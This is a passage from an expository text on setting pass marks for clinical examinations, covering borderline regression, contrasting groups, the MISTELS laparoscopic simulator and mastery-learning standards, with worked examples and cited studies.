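Like the GMC, many organisers add up the station pass marks and then add one standard error of measurement (SEM) to reduce false passes. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* gives the formula:

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − Cronbach's alpha)

If the scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and alpha is 0.8, the SEM is 2.7 points. A more reliable examination has a higher alpha, so it needs a smaller margin.

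An older GMC review of PLAB justified the margin by warning that candidates without the necessary skills could pass by trying repeatedly, through luck or familiarity with the material. For a candidate whose score would exactly equal the unadjusted mark if there were no measurement error, the margin reduces the chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts from 88 per cent to about 41 per cent.

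The margin depends on alpha, so the way alpha is calculated can change who passes. Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* describes a dispute in November 2025 over an examination for British general practitioners. Candidates carry out 12 simulated consultations, and an examiner gives three scores for each. A group of assessment specialists complained that the Royal College of General Practitioners calculated alpha as if all 36 scores were independent. The three scores from a consultation share an examiner and a case, so treating them as independent can make the examination look more reliable than it is. The critics estimated that the error lowered the pass mark by two or three marks and let through more than 150 extra candidates a year. The college replied that its methodology was "robust and evidence-based".

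Some examinations also require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, often a fixed number, so that a few excellent performances cannot make up for many poor ones. The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021) requires candidates to pass two-thirds of the stations, however hard they are.

Homer's *Setting defensible minimum stations passed standards in OSCE type assessments* compares four ways of letting the minimum vary:

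- Requiring the same percentage of stations as the overall pass mark is simple, but there is no reason why a borderline candidate should pass exactly that share.
- Taking the typical number of stations passed by candidates close to the overall pass mark fails when there are no such candidates, which happened in two of 442 PLAB 2 examinations.
- Estimating a borderline candidate's chance of passing each station, and adding up these chances, ran into problems at about 9 per cent of stations.
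- Fitting a line to the number of stations each candidate passed and their total score, and reading off the number at the overall pass mark, always gave an answer.

Homer recommends the line. In one examination, it gave 9.7 stations passed at the overall pass mark, which rounds up to a minimum of 10 out of 18. Two candidates reached the overall pass mark but failed because they passed fewer than 10 stations.

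The GMC adopted this approach in January 2024, replacing a fixed minimum of 10 out of 16 stations. Homer's 2026 review covers 549 examinations and 32,234 results. Among the examinations with all 16 stations, the minimum was 9 in 51 per cent, 10 in 48 per cent and 11 in the rest. The overall pass rate was 63.7 per cent; under the fixed minimum it would have been 59.0 per cent. The change turned 1,522 fails into passes and seven passes into fails. Homer suggests that the old minimum may have been too high. The pass rate alone can't show whether it was, but the new minimum at least has a stated connection to how borderline candidates perform.

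### When ratings and scores disagree

Regression works only if candidates with better ratings also have higher checklist scores. Organisers usually check this with R², the squared correlation between ratings and checklist scores. Abed and Elaraby consider an R² of at least 0.5 reasonable. In the Korean OSCE, R² ranged from 0.28 to 0.64.

A weak correlation also tends to raise the pass mark. The regression line always passes through the average rating and the average score, and its slope is

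b = r × (standard deviation of scores ÷ standard deviation of ratings)

where r is the correlation. If the spread of scores and ratings stays the same, a weaker correlation makes the line flatter. In the invented example, the average rating is 2.9 and the average score is 71.9. Halving the correlation would halve the slope to 5.5, and the pass mark would rise from 62 to about 67. The flatter the line, the closer the pass mark is to the average score, and most candidates in a typical OSCE are better than borderline.

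This may explain the seizure station in Korea, where the regression mark was 2.9 points above the borderline-group mark. R² was only 0.28 at this station, the lowest in the examination, so a flat regression line may have raised the regression mark. Park and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the small borderline group of 17 students, which they think biased the borderline-group mark upwards. That seems less likely, because the borderline-group mark was the lower of the two and raising it would have narrowed the gap.

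The same effect may be widespread. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, used a statistical model to remove examiners' strictness and other sources of error from the scores and ratings in 442 PLAB 2 examinations. Regression on the corrected data gave steeper lines and an average pass mark of 43.7 per cent, down from 46.8. Homer describes this as the first evidence that borderline regression may set pass marks systematically too high. If that is confirmed, these pass marks already include part of the safety margin that adding an SEM is meant to provide.

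A single odd result can have a similar effect. Suppose the failing candidate in the invented example had scored 75 instead of 45, perhaps by completing most of the checklist while treating the patient roughly. The regression mark would rise from 62 to about 71, because candidates at the ends of the rating scale have the most influence on the slope. The borderline-group mark would stay at 68, because it is calculated only from that group's scores.

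Looking at the plot for each station is a simple way to find such problems. Organisers can then investigate the odd result, use an earlier pass mark for that station, or leave the station out. The GMC sometimes excludes stations from PLAB 2, and in Homer's 2026 review, 83 of the 549 examinations had one or two stations excluded. A low R² may also mean that the checklist is poor. In that case, the candidate who treated the patient roughly deserved to fail, and the checklist should include an item for rough treatment.

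### How many candidates are enough?

With few candidates, the line can change a lot depending on who sits the examination. Homer, Pell and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying error in OSCE standard setting for varying cohort sizes*, measured this by resampling results from four OSCEs, each with 17 to 21 stations and 272 to 327 students. For each of several group sizes, they drew 1,000 random groups of students, allowing the same student to appear more than once in a group, and calculated the pass marks for every group. The standard deviation of those pass marks is the standard error.

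| Candidates | Standard error of the overall pass mark (percentage points) | Average standard error of a station's pass mark (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full year group (272 to 327) | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| 15 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |

The error roughly doubles when the number of candidates falls to a quarter. Homer and colleagues consider it unacceptably large for groups of fewer than 50. That limit seems cautious for the overall pass mark, where an error of 0.9 points is only a third of a typical SEM of 2.7, although it moves the pass mark in the same direction for every candidate. The limit is easier to justify for single stations, where errors of around three points can decide whether someone passes the minimum number of stations. Homer and colleagues see this as a reason to use only the overall pass mark.

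The imaginary small groups were based on data from large medical schools, where many examiners work in parallel. Further analysis suggested that the figures may be about 20 per cent too high for a school with one examiner at each station.

Results from real small examinations are more encouraging. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2019), in *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs*, checked R² and the spread of scores in three settings:

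- PLAB 2, with 30 to 35 candidates at a time, had problems at about 5 per cent of stations.
- A second-stage OSCE, for 20 to 50 medical students who had done poorly in the first stage, had problems at 14 per cent.
- Examinations for physician associates, who work alongside doctors, typically had 20 to 30 candidates and problems at 12 per cent.

The problems usually arose when nearly all candidates performed alike. At one knee examination station, the examiner used only two of the five possible ratings for 22 candidates, and R² was 0.14. These findings show that regression can produce a sensible line with about 30 candidates if their abilities vary enough. They do not contradict the resampling results, because a small group's pass mark can be imprecise even when R² is satisfactory.

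When the regression line fits the scores poorly, Homer and colleagues recommend using the station's pass mark from an earlier, larger examination. Schools that reuse a station unchanged can also combine its results from several years. Adding stations also helps but is expensive.

*The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, a review published in February 2026, reports that South African postgraduate examinations currently use a modified Angoff method because they often have few candidates. It also reports that educators at Stellenbosch University in South Africa introduced borderline regression to replace a fixed pass mark of 50 per cent. Their examiners rated each candidate as clearly a family physician, clearly not one, or borderline. The results from Britain suggest that organisers with few candidates could try regression on their past data before ruling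 it out.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Borderline regression can correct for an examiner who is strict with the checklist. If an examiner gives everyone five points too few but rates them normally, the line in the first example becomes 35 + 11 × rating. The pass mark falls from 62 to 57, and the same candidates pass. The GMC's *Report of analyses of PLAB Part 2 to the General Medical Council* says regression produces standards that better reflect such differences between examiners and the difficulty of the stations.

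Strict ratings have the opposite effect. If an examiner scores the checklist normally but rates everyone one step too low, performances that deserved "good" become "borderline", and the pass mark rises to 73. Examiners who score strictly also tend to rate strictly, and Homer's 2022 study found a correlation of 0.76 between the two kinds of strictness. When an examiner is strict in both, the pass mark may hardly move while scores fall, so more candidates fail.

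In *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, Homer (2020) estimated how much examiners affect pass marks at PLAB 2, where one examiner sees every candidate at a station. The data covered 349 examinations, 547 examiners and 330 stations. Differences between examiners accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in station pass marks and differences between stations for only 6 per cent, even though the method's pass marks are meant to follow the difficulty of the task. Some of the examiner effect usefully corrects for strict checklist scoring, but Homer could not separate out that part without candidates' scores.

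The differences largely even out over a whole examination. Homer calculated the pass mark that examiners of average strictness would have set, and the actual mark before the SEM was always within about five percentage points of it. After the GMC added the SEM, the final pass mark was at least as high as this fairer mark in 96 per cent of examinations. Adding the SEM protects patients from false passes, but it doesn't help candidates who happen to get examiners who set high pass marks, because it raises those marks further.

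Organisers can reduce the differences by training examiners together. They can brief examiners on what borderline students do, as Abed and Elaraby did, and also show them examples. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* describes videos of three real students taking a history from a returning traveller. Each video came with an agreed score and the reasons for it.

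Homer also considers adjusting pass marks for examiners' strictness. This is easier to defend than adjusting one candidate's score, since nobody can know whether a strict examiner was too strict with that candidate. But at PLAB 2 it would make little difference in most examinations as long as the GMC continued to add the SEM.

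## How do contrasting groups set a pass mark?

In the contrasting-groups method, the organisers give the same test to a group of people who are competent and a group who are not, then plot each group's scores as a curve. The pass mark is the score where the two curves cross, so a score above it is more typical of the competent group than of the other group. The method doesn't require anyone to identify a borderline candidate.

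Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The average is 55 in the group that is not competent and 75 in the competent group. Because the curves have the same shape, they cross halfway between the averages, at 65. A pass mark of 65 is one standard deviation from each average, so 15.9 per cent of the people who are not competent pass and 15.9 per cent of the competent people fail. If one group's scores are more spread out, the crossing point usually moves towards the average of the other group.

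### Ratings or experience

Organisers can form the groups by having examiners judge each performance, or by recruiting people with different amounts of experience, usually novices and experts.

Judging performances only works if the judges can recognise competence. Zieky and Perie strongly recommend hiding the scores from the judges. A judge who knows the first few candidates' scores may judge everyone else against them, which distorts the results if those candidates are unusual. In an OSCE, the examiner who gives the global rating has usually just filled in the checklist, so the rating may partly repeat the checklist score and make the two groups look more distinct than they are. Having a second examiner rate a recording without the checklist would avoid this.

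When the groups are formed by experience, nobody has to judge their performances. According to *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies* (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018), one group should be novices who are not supposed to pass, and the other should be experienced people who should all pass. Simulators make such novices easier to find, because a beginner can attempt a whole procedure without endangering a patient. Many studies of new simulators already compare novices with experts, so setting a pass mark takes little extra work. But the pass mark only separates candidates who score more like experts from those who score more like novices, and a trainee in the second group could still be safe to operate.

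When ratings determine the groups and nearly everyone is competent, the incompetent group can be too small to calculate a pass mark. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a study of surgical trainees in which de Montbrun and colleagues could not calculate some contrasting-groups pass marks for this reason.

### Reading the pass mark from percentages

Organisers who use ratings can calculate what share of the candidates at each score the judges considered competent, and set the pass mark where that share is 50 per cent. This method does not assume that scores follow bell curves. If the judges cannot rate everyone, Zieky and Perie suggest choosing candidates evenly across the range where the pass mark might lie, for example ten from each five-point band. The candidates chosen from a band must represent everyone who scored in it.

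With so few candidates per band, the percentages often zigzag. The organisers can smooth them by averaging each band with the bands on either side, as in this invented example:

| Score | Candidates judged | Judged competent | Share competent | Smoothed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 | 10 | 2 | 20% | |
| 60 to 64 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 37% |
| 65 to 69 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 53% |
| 70 to 74 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 67% |
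| 75 to 79 | 10 | 9 | 90% | |

The unsmoothed share reaches 50 per cent in the second band and then falls. The smoothed share rises steadily, and a straight line between the midpoints of the second and third bands reaches 50 per cent at 66. Other smoothing methods can give slightly different pass marks. Zieky and Perie therefore advise choosing the method before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse the organisers of picking the method that gave the result they wanted.

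### When a false pass does more harm

Setting the pass mark at the score where half the candidates are competent treats a false pass and a false fail as equally bad. If a false pass is worse, examiners can use the contrasting-groups method to calculate how much higher the pass mark should be.

Let k be how many times worse a false pass is than a false fail, and q the share of candidates who are not competent. The expected harm per candidate at a pass mark c is:

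harm = k × q × (chance that a candidate who is not competent passes) + (1 − q) × (chance that a competent candidate fails)

Raising the pass mark slightly prevents some false passes and causes some false fails. The number of each depends on the heights of the two curves at c, which are f₀ for the group that is not competent and f₁ for the competent group. The harm is lowest where the gain from raising the mark further equals the loss:

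k × q × f₀(c) = (1 − q) × f₁(c)

For two bell curves with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of f₁/f₀ is

[(c − μ₀)² − (c − μ₁)²] ÷ 2σ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)(c − m) ÷ σ²

where m is the midpoint between the averages. Setting this equal to the logarithm of kq/(1 − q) and solving for c gives the best pass mark:

c = m + σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) × ln[kq/(1 − q)]

In the first example, m is 65 and σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) is 100/20, or 5. If the groups are equally common and a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail, the best pass mark is 65 + 5 × ln 4, or about 71.9. With 100 people in each group, raising the pass mark from 65 to 71.9 reduces the total harm from 79 to 56, counting each false fail as 1 and each false pass as 4.

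| A false pass is worse by a factor of | Best pass mark | Share competent at that mark | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 68.5 | 67% | 8.9% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 70.5 | 75% | 6.1% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 71.9 | 80% | 4.5% | 37.9% |

The percentages in the third column depend only on k, not on the shape of the curves. Zieky and Perie give the same figures for factors of two and three. In the smoothing example, if a false pass were twice as bad as a false fail, the pass mark would be about 72, where the smoothed share is 67 per cent.

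Few people can say offhand how many times worse one error is than the other. Zieky and Perie suggest asking them to imagine 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and choose whether to pass or fail them all. The organisers then change the mix until the person cannot decide. Someone who is undecided at 80 qualified and 20 unqualified people considers 20 false passes as bad as 80 false fails, so they consider one false pass four times as bad as one false fail.

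The best pass mark also depends on how common each group is. If 90 per cent of candidates are competent and a false pass is still four times as bad as a false fail, the formula gives about 61, below the point where the curves cross. About 28 per cent of the candidates who are not competent would then pass, but few candidates are in that group. Studies that recruit ten novices and ten experts therefore cannot show which pass mark would do the least harm in a real examination, where the proportions are different.

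A school might reasonably refuse to lower the pass mark in a stronger year, since a candidate could then pass with a score that would have failed in a weaker one. Minimising harm across all candidates and holding each candidate to the same score are different aims. Organisers who want the same pass mark every year can base the calculation on a fixed mix of candidates.

### The pass mark for a laparoscopic simulator

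In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, surgeons work through small openings with long instruments while watching a screen. MISTELS, a simulator from McGill University, tests these skills with five tasks in a covered box. Candidates move plastic rings between pegs, cut a circle from gauze, tie off a foam tube with a ready-made loop, and sew two stitches, each with a different knot. MISTELS became the basis for the manual part of the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) examination, which an American surgical society runs.

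Each task has a time limit. The raw score is the number of seconds left, minus penalties for errors such as a loose knot. The organisers express this as a percentage of a target based on excellent senior trainees, so 100 is an excellent score. For example, a candidate who finishes with 180 seconds left and has 20 penalty points gets a raw score of 160. If the target were 200, the score for the task would be 80.

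*Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery* (Fried, Feldman and colleagues, 2004) reports that the scores of junior and senior surgeons overlapped very little. Fraser and colleagues set the pass mark in 2003 using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows, for every possible pass mark, the share of the competent group that passes (the sensitivity) and the share of the other group that fails (the specificity). They chose a total of 270, an average of 54 per task. Sensitivity and specificity were both above 0.80, so this mark misclassified fewer than 20 per cent of each group.

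Fried and colleagues write that this mark maximises sensitivity, specificity, and the positive and negative predictive values. A single mark can't normally maximise all four, because raising it increases specificity and lowers sensitivity, so 270 is better described as a balance between them. The sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest where the two groups' curves cross, if the curves are drawn with equal areas.

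The predictive values were also above 0.80. They are the share of passing candidates who are competent and the share of failing candidates who are not, and both depend on what proportion of all candidates are competent. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are competent, and sensitivity and specificity are both exactly 0.80. Then 72 competent candidates pass and 18 fail, while two of the 10 who are not competent pass and eight fail. Of the 74 who pass, 72 are competent, but 18 of the 26 who fail are competent too.

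The total is also compensatory. In a sample of 215 surgeons and trainees, Fried and colleagues found an average score of 67.5 for the senior group. Someone who reached this score on four tasks and got nothing on the fifth would have exactly 270. (Had the researchers set the pass mark at the seniors' own average, 39 per cent of the seniors would have failed.)

### The gap between novices and experts

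When the two groups' scores are far apart, the contrasting-groups method gives little guidance on where between them to set the pass mark. Jørgensen and colleagues include an ultrasound test in which ten novices averaged 1.5 and ten experts 4.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. The pass mark of 3 separated the groups perfectly. But if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, any pass mark from about 2.43 to 3.47 would pass fewer than 1 per cent of novices and fail fewer than 1 per cent of experts.

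The organisers' choice among these marks hardly affects the novices and experts, but it greatly affects trainees in between. If a class of trainees averaged 3.0 with the same standard deviation, 92 per cent would pass with the mark set at 2.43 and only 12 per cent with it set at 3.47. The study's near-zero error rates do not show which of those results is right.

A wide gap between the groups also makes the relative harm of errors seem unimportant. In the ultrasound example, making a false pass four times as bad would raise the best pass mark by only 0.08, because almost nobody in either group scores near the line, where results are in doubt. Organisers could fill the gap by recruiting trainees of intermediate skill and having judges decide, from recordings and without seeing scores, which of them are competent. This would take more work than comparing novices with experts, but it would provide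 evidence about people near the pass mark.

The definition of a novice can also change the pass mark. *A validated test has been developed for assessment of manual small incision* (2023) describes a simulator test for a cataract operation. Ten of the 15 novices had no experience of cataract surgery with either of two techniques. The other five were experienced cataract surgeons who had never used the technique in the test.

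Suppose a third of the not-competent group in the first worked example had similar experience and averaged 65 instead of 55. The whole group's average would rise to 58.3, and its scores would be more spread out. A bell curve fitted to the group would then cross the competent group's curve at about 66.4 instead of 65, so candidates would need about 1.4 more points to pass even though the standard had not changed.

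### Small groups and odd results

Experts are hard to recruit, and many studies have only about ten. If the groups in the first worked example had ten people each, the standard error of the crossing point would be about 2.2 points, even if the organisers knew the standard deviation exactly. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60.6 to 69.4. With a pass mark at the lower end, 7.5 per cent of competent candidates would fail, and with one at the upper end, 29 per cent would.

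Error rates from small groups are also unreliable. If none of ten experts fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two versions of each error rate. The observed rate is the share of people in the study who were on the wrong side of the pass mark. The theoretical rate is the share of the fitted bell curve on the wrong side. They calculated both for published studies, including these:

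| Test | Novices and experts | Novices who passed (observed) | Novices who passed (theoretical) | Experts who failed (observed) | Experts who failed (theoretical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic laparoscopy | 20 and 20 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Colonoscopy, case 1 | 11 and 10 | 9.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Colonoscopy, case 2 | 11 and 10 | 9.1% | 7.2% | 70.0% | 44.6% |

In the first colonoscopy case, one novice passed (9.1 per cent) and no experts failed. These observed rates suggest that the test passes too many novices, but a single novice is weak evidence, and in the theoretical rates experts fail more often than novices pass. Jørgensen and colleagues found that the observed and theoretical rates tended to be closer in larger groups.

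Theoretical rates are reliable only when a bell curve fits the scores well. In the second colonoscopy case, seven of the ten experts scored below the pass mark of 93, yet the experts' average was 106.9 and their standard deviation was 102.5. A few very high scores must have raised both. The theoretical failure rate of 44.6 per cent is calculated from a bell curve that fits these scores poorly, so the observed rate of 70 per cent probably describes these experts better. Either rate is far too high for a usable pass mark. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that theoretical rates cannot make up for a small sample, because the average and standard deviation come from the same few people.

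Reporting the rates of false passes and false fails can expose a weak pass mark. *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* (2023) describes three tasks on pig tissue, each given a time-based score and a rating-scale score. With the pass marks set for closing the heart's atrium and stitching the mitral valve, few novices passed and few experts failed. For the third task, freeing an artery from the chest wall, the time-based score had a high theoretical rate of false passes, and the rating scale had a high theoretical rate of false fails. The researchers concluded that this task's pass mark was unreliable and needed more work before use.

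Another weakness of all these error rates is that the researchers counted errors in the same people they had used to set the pass mark. A mark fitted to one small group will usually misclassify more people in the next. Testing it on new novices and experts would give a fairer estimate.

### Experience is not competence

When seven of ten experts fail a colonoscopy test, the pass mark could be too high, the test could be measuring the wrong thing, or the experts could be less competent than their experience suggests. The contrasting-groups method cannot show which explanation is right when experience is the only evidence of competence.

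Scores also overlapped between experience levels in the MISTELS sample. Of the 66 trainees in their third or fourth year, 29 per cent reached the senior group's average, while 39 per cent of the seniors did not. Scores were still a good guide to skill with real patients. Among 19 people, they correlated at 0.81 with observers' ratings of how well each person removed a gallbladder. This supports using the simulator as a test, but 19 people are too few to show that 270 is the right pass mark.

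Researchers usually measured these scores on a person's first attempt, but examination candidates practise beforehand. *Two year skill retention and certification exam performance* reports that 20 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) averaged 413 on the manual part of the FLS examination after a training programme. The pass mark was still 270, about five of the group's standard deviations below its average.

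Practice can reverse the expected order of the groups' scores. *Trends in the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery® (FLS) certification exam* covers 7,232 examinations from 2008 to 2016. Residents in their first two years scored slightly higher on the manual part than more experienced candidates. Two of these 464 residents failed it, compared with 26 of the 485 practising surgeons. The researchers suggest that the junior residents may have been more motivated to practise. Grouping these candidates by experience would have given the novices a higher average than the experts.

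The junior residents may have become good at these tasks. Fried and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 residents either practised on MISTELS weekly for six weeks or did not practise. Those who practised were better at sewing two loops of bowel together, so the training improved more than their MISTELS scores. But a score of 270 may mean something different for a resident who has practised for weeks than for a surgeon trying the tasks for the first time. To find out, researchers would have to watch candidates who had practised operate, and compare those who scored just above 270 with those who scored just below.

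## Where should the pass mark stand when every trainee must reach it?

In mastery learning, every trainee practises and retakes a test until they reach the same pass mark, so training time varies from person to person. McGaghie, Barsuk and Wayne (2020), in *Comprehensive Healthcare Simulation*, describe how Northwestern University in Chicago uses this approach. Internal medicine residents must reach the pass mark for inserting a central venous catheter (a tube into a large vein) on a simulator before they start work in intensive care.

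*Making the Case for Mastery Learning Assessments* (Lineberry, Park and colleagues, 2015) defines mastery as readiness for the next phase of instruction, which is a lower standard than the word implies in everyday speech. In this sense, a medical student has mastered genetic mutation once they understand it well enough to start learning about inheritance, even if they know far less about it than a geneticist. Lineberry and colleagues warn that judges who have the everyday meaning in mind may set needlessly high pass marks.

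*Setting Mastery Learning Standards* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2015) says that trainees who reach the pass mark should be well prepared to succeed in the next stage of training or practice, so the mark is a kind of prediction.

### Why borderline candidates and failure rates no longer fit

If the organisers of a mastery programme set the pass mark at a borderline candidate's expected score, they would send barely competent trainees to treat patients.

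Simulators make the problem worse because people often perform less well on wards, which are more stressful and distracting. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that a trainee who is minimally competent on a simulator may fall below that level with a real patient. If safe performance required 75 per cent of a checklist and trainees typically lost ten percentage points on the ward, they would need about 85 per cent on the simulator.

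A tolerated failure rate makes little sense either, because a trainee who fails practises and tries again. McGaghie and colleagues report that judges using the Hofstee method in mastery programmes usually accept any failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The failure rate then no longer limits the pass mark, but the pass mark still depends on which scores the organisers use.

McGaghie and colleagues give sample scores for 57 residents who performed a lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from around the spinal cord, on a simulator. The average was 46 per cent before training and 94 per cent afterwards. If the judges accepted any failure rate and a pass mark between 80 and 95 per cent, the Hofstee pass mark would be about 80.5 per cent using the scores from before training and 90.8 per cent using those from afterwards. On a 21-item checklist, which fits the reported percentages, trainees would need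 17 items using the earlier scores and 20 using the later ones, even though the judges' answers were the same. Yudkowsky and colleagues consider the Hofstee method arguably inappropriate for mastery learning.

### Asking about a well-prepared trainee

Mastery Angoff keeps the arithmetic of the Angoff method but replaces the borderline candidate with a well-prepared one. The judges first agree on what "well prepared" means. McGaghie and colleagues' instructions for lumbar puncture describe a resident who is ready to perform the procedure safely and successfully on live patients with minimal supervision. The organisers also tell the judges that residents can practise and retest without penalty.

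Each judge then estimates what percentage of well-prepared residents would perform each item correctly in the simulation laboratory, and the organisers combine the estimates as usual.

Hard items therefore lower the pass mark less when judges picture well-prepared residents instead of borderline ones. Before training, only 14 per cent of the residents in McGaghie and colleagues' pilot data measured the pressure of the spinal fluid. A judge might expect half of borderline residents to remember this step, which would lower an ordinary Angoff pass mark. The same judge might expect 95 per cent of well-prepared residents to do it. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an item doesn't become less important just because many past trainees got it wrong.

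In *Education Research*, a study of neurology residents who treated simulated strokes, twelve senior doctors at six institutions estimated how minimally competent and well-prepared residents would perform. A minimally competent resident was only borderline ready for promotion and probably still needed some supervision. A well-prepared resident was clearly ready, and a supervisor could trust them to start appropriate care in many situations. The average estimates were 66 per cent for the minimally competent resident and 85 per cent for the well-prepared one in one case, and 61 and 82 per cent in another. However, the same doctors made both estimates, and people asked to compare two kinds of resident are likely to make them look different.

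### Separate marks for essential items

A Mastery Angoff pass mark is still compensatory, so a trainee can miss a vital step and make up for it elsewhere. The Patient Safety method prevents this by setting two marks. Judges first classify an item as essential if it affects the safety of the patient or provider, the patient's comfort, or the outcome of the procedure. They then say what percentage of the essential items, and what percentage of the other items, trainees should perform correctly before they treat patients. The organisers average the judges' answers to set each mark, and trainees must reach both.

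Suppose a checklist has 20 items, five of which are essential, and the judges require all five plus ten of the other 15. Trainees need at least 15 items to pass, the same number as under a single pass mark of 75 per cent.

| Trainee | Essential items (of 5) | Other items (of 15) | Total | Single 75% mark | Separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 16 (80%) | Pass | Fail |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 (75%) | Pass | Pass |
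| C | 5 | 9 | 14 (70%) | Fail | Fail |

Trainee A performs 16 of the 20 items but misses an essential one, perhaps by not cleaning the skin before inserting a needle. A passes under the single mark but has to practise more under the conjunctive rule. Trainee B performs 15 items and passes under both.

A fails under the conjunctive rule only because the judges required every essential item. If the essential mark were 80 per cent, A's four out of five would be enough. In the 2025 physical therapy study, *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, the marks were 85.0 per cent for 14 essential items and 66.1 per cent for the other 34. A student could therefore miss two essential items and still pass.

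The pass mark also depends on how judges define "essential". On the lumbar puncture checklist, numbing the skin affects comfort, draping the patient affects safety, and the direction of the needle affects the outcome. Judges who count all three effects could class nearly every item as essential, and the method would then become a single high pass mark with a few exceptions. The physical therapy researchers classed an item as essential only if it affected patient safety and all the judges agreed. They also asked judges about a minimally competent student, so organisers can set separate marks for essential and other items without basing them on a well-prepared trainee.

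Experts seem to expect more of trainees on the items they consider most important. *Consensus-Based Expert Development of Critical Items for Direct Observation*, a study of bedside ultrasound, also reports higher pass marks for critical items than for the rest.

A simpler alternative is to keep one overall mark and make a few items compulsory. McGaghie and colleagues ask the panel at the end of the session whether it can agree on any such items. The final rule might then require trainees to score 92 per cent overall and perform items 1, 3 and 5 correctly.

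### Four methods for the same procedure

*A Comparison of Approaches for Mastery Learning Standard Setting* (Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) compared the two mastery methods with the ordinary Angoff and Hofstee methods. In 2015, twelve physicians expert in inserting central venous catheters used all four methods to set pass marks for two checklists. One checklist covered insertion through the internal jugular vein in the neck, and the other covered insertion through the subclavian vein under the collarbone.

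| Method | Internal jugular vein | Subclavian vein |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 91% | 90% |
| Hofstee | 88% | 90% |
| Mastery Angoff | 98% | 98% |
| Patient Safety | 98% | 98% |

The researchers then applied the 98 per cent mark to the past scores of 143 residents. More practice and another test would have been needed by 55 of the 123 residents (45 per cent) who had passed the jugular examination under the older marks, and by 36 of the 130 (28 per cent) who had passed the subclavian examination.

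A difference of only two items produced these figures. According to McGaghie and colleagues, trainees could miss up to three items under the older marks and only one under Mastery Angoff. If three misses left a score of about 90 per cent, the checklist probably had around 30 items, and 98 per cent of 30 is 29.4. Rounding up to 30 would allow no misses and send even more residents back to practise.

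Mastery Angoff and the Patient Safety method gave identical marks, but the same 12 physicians used both. A separate panel for each method would have provided better evidence that the methods agree.

The study also did not examine whether the higher mark protects patients. McGaghie and colleagues report that training with the Angoff and Hofstee marks led to better patient care and lower costs, and they cite research that includes work on reducing catheter bloodstream infections. The older marks may therefore have been high enough. Researchers could compare complications among the 55 residents' patients with complications among patients of the 68 who would have passed under either mark. But serious complications may be too rare for groups of this size to give a clear answer.

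### Showing judges how trainees performed

Organisers who use the ordinary Angoff method often show judges performance data to keep their estimates realistic. *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments* (Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such data also changes a Mastery Angoff pass mark. The written test had 35 questions about telemetry, the continuous monitoring of hospital patients' heart rhythms.

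Twelve physicians rated every question without any data. Immediately afterwards, they saw what percentage of 30 third-year residents and 14 cardiology fellows had answered each question correctly in a pilot, and rated the questions again. The pass mark rose from 86.2 to 86.9 per cent, but trainees still needed 31 correct answers, and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23).

Estimates for individual questions changed more. The pilot group had averaged 97.5 per cent on the four questions whose estimates rose most, and 49.5 per cent on the four whose estimates fell most. The judges were therefore adjusting their estimates towards the data, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. When judges had estimated close to 100 per cent for a question, even poor results hardly changed their estimates, apparently because they thought every trainee must know the answer.

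Prenner and colleagues conclude that organisers do not need to show judges baseline data when they use Mastery Angoff. Their experiment supports this only weakly. The judges saw the data only moments after giving their own estimates, and they knew that the pilot group had received no formal telemetry teaching. No comparison group used the ordinary Angoff method, and judges using that method do not always respond to data either. In an earlier study at Northwestern, showing judges data raised an Angoff pass mark for catheter insertion only slightly and did not change how many trainees passed. By contrast, judges in a study of the American medical licensing examination changed their estimates significantly to fit the data, even when the researchers had altered it.

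The pass mark may also have been too high, since 28 of the 30 residents and all 14 fellows in the pilot scored below it. The residents were at the end of their third year, usually the last in American internal medicine training. It may be that nearly all of them read heart monitors too poorly to work safely, or that safe work does not require 31 correct answers. Prenner and colleagues could not tell which because they did not collect data on patient care.

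Yudkowsky and colleagues recommend that judges set mastery pass marks using more informative data that match each trainee's simulator score with how that trainee later treated real patients.

### Using experienced practitioners as the benchmark

In proficiency-based progression, trainees must reach a proficiency benchmark, set at the average measured performance of experienced practitioners, before they move on. Anthony Gallagher, an experimental psychologist, has long argued for the approach and helped to test it in a 2015 trial. In that trial, reported in *A Proficiency-Based Progression Training Curriculum Coupled With a Model Simulator*, Angelo, Ryu and colleagues taught 44 orthopaedic residents to perform a three-anchor Bankart repair, a keyhole operation for an unstable shoulder in which the surgeon reattaches torn tissue to the rim of the socket.

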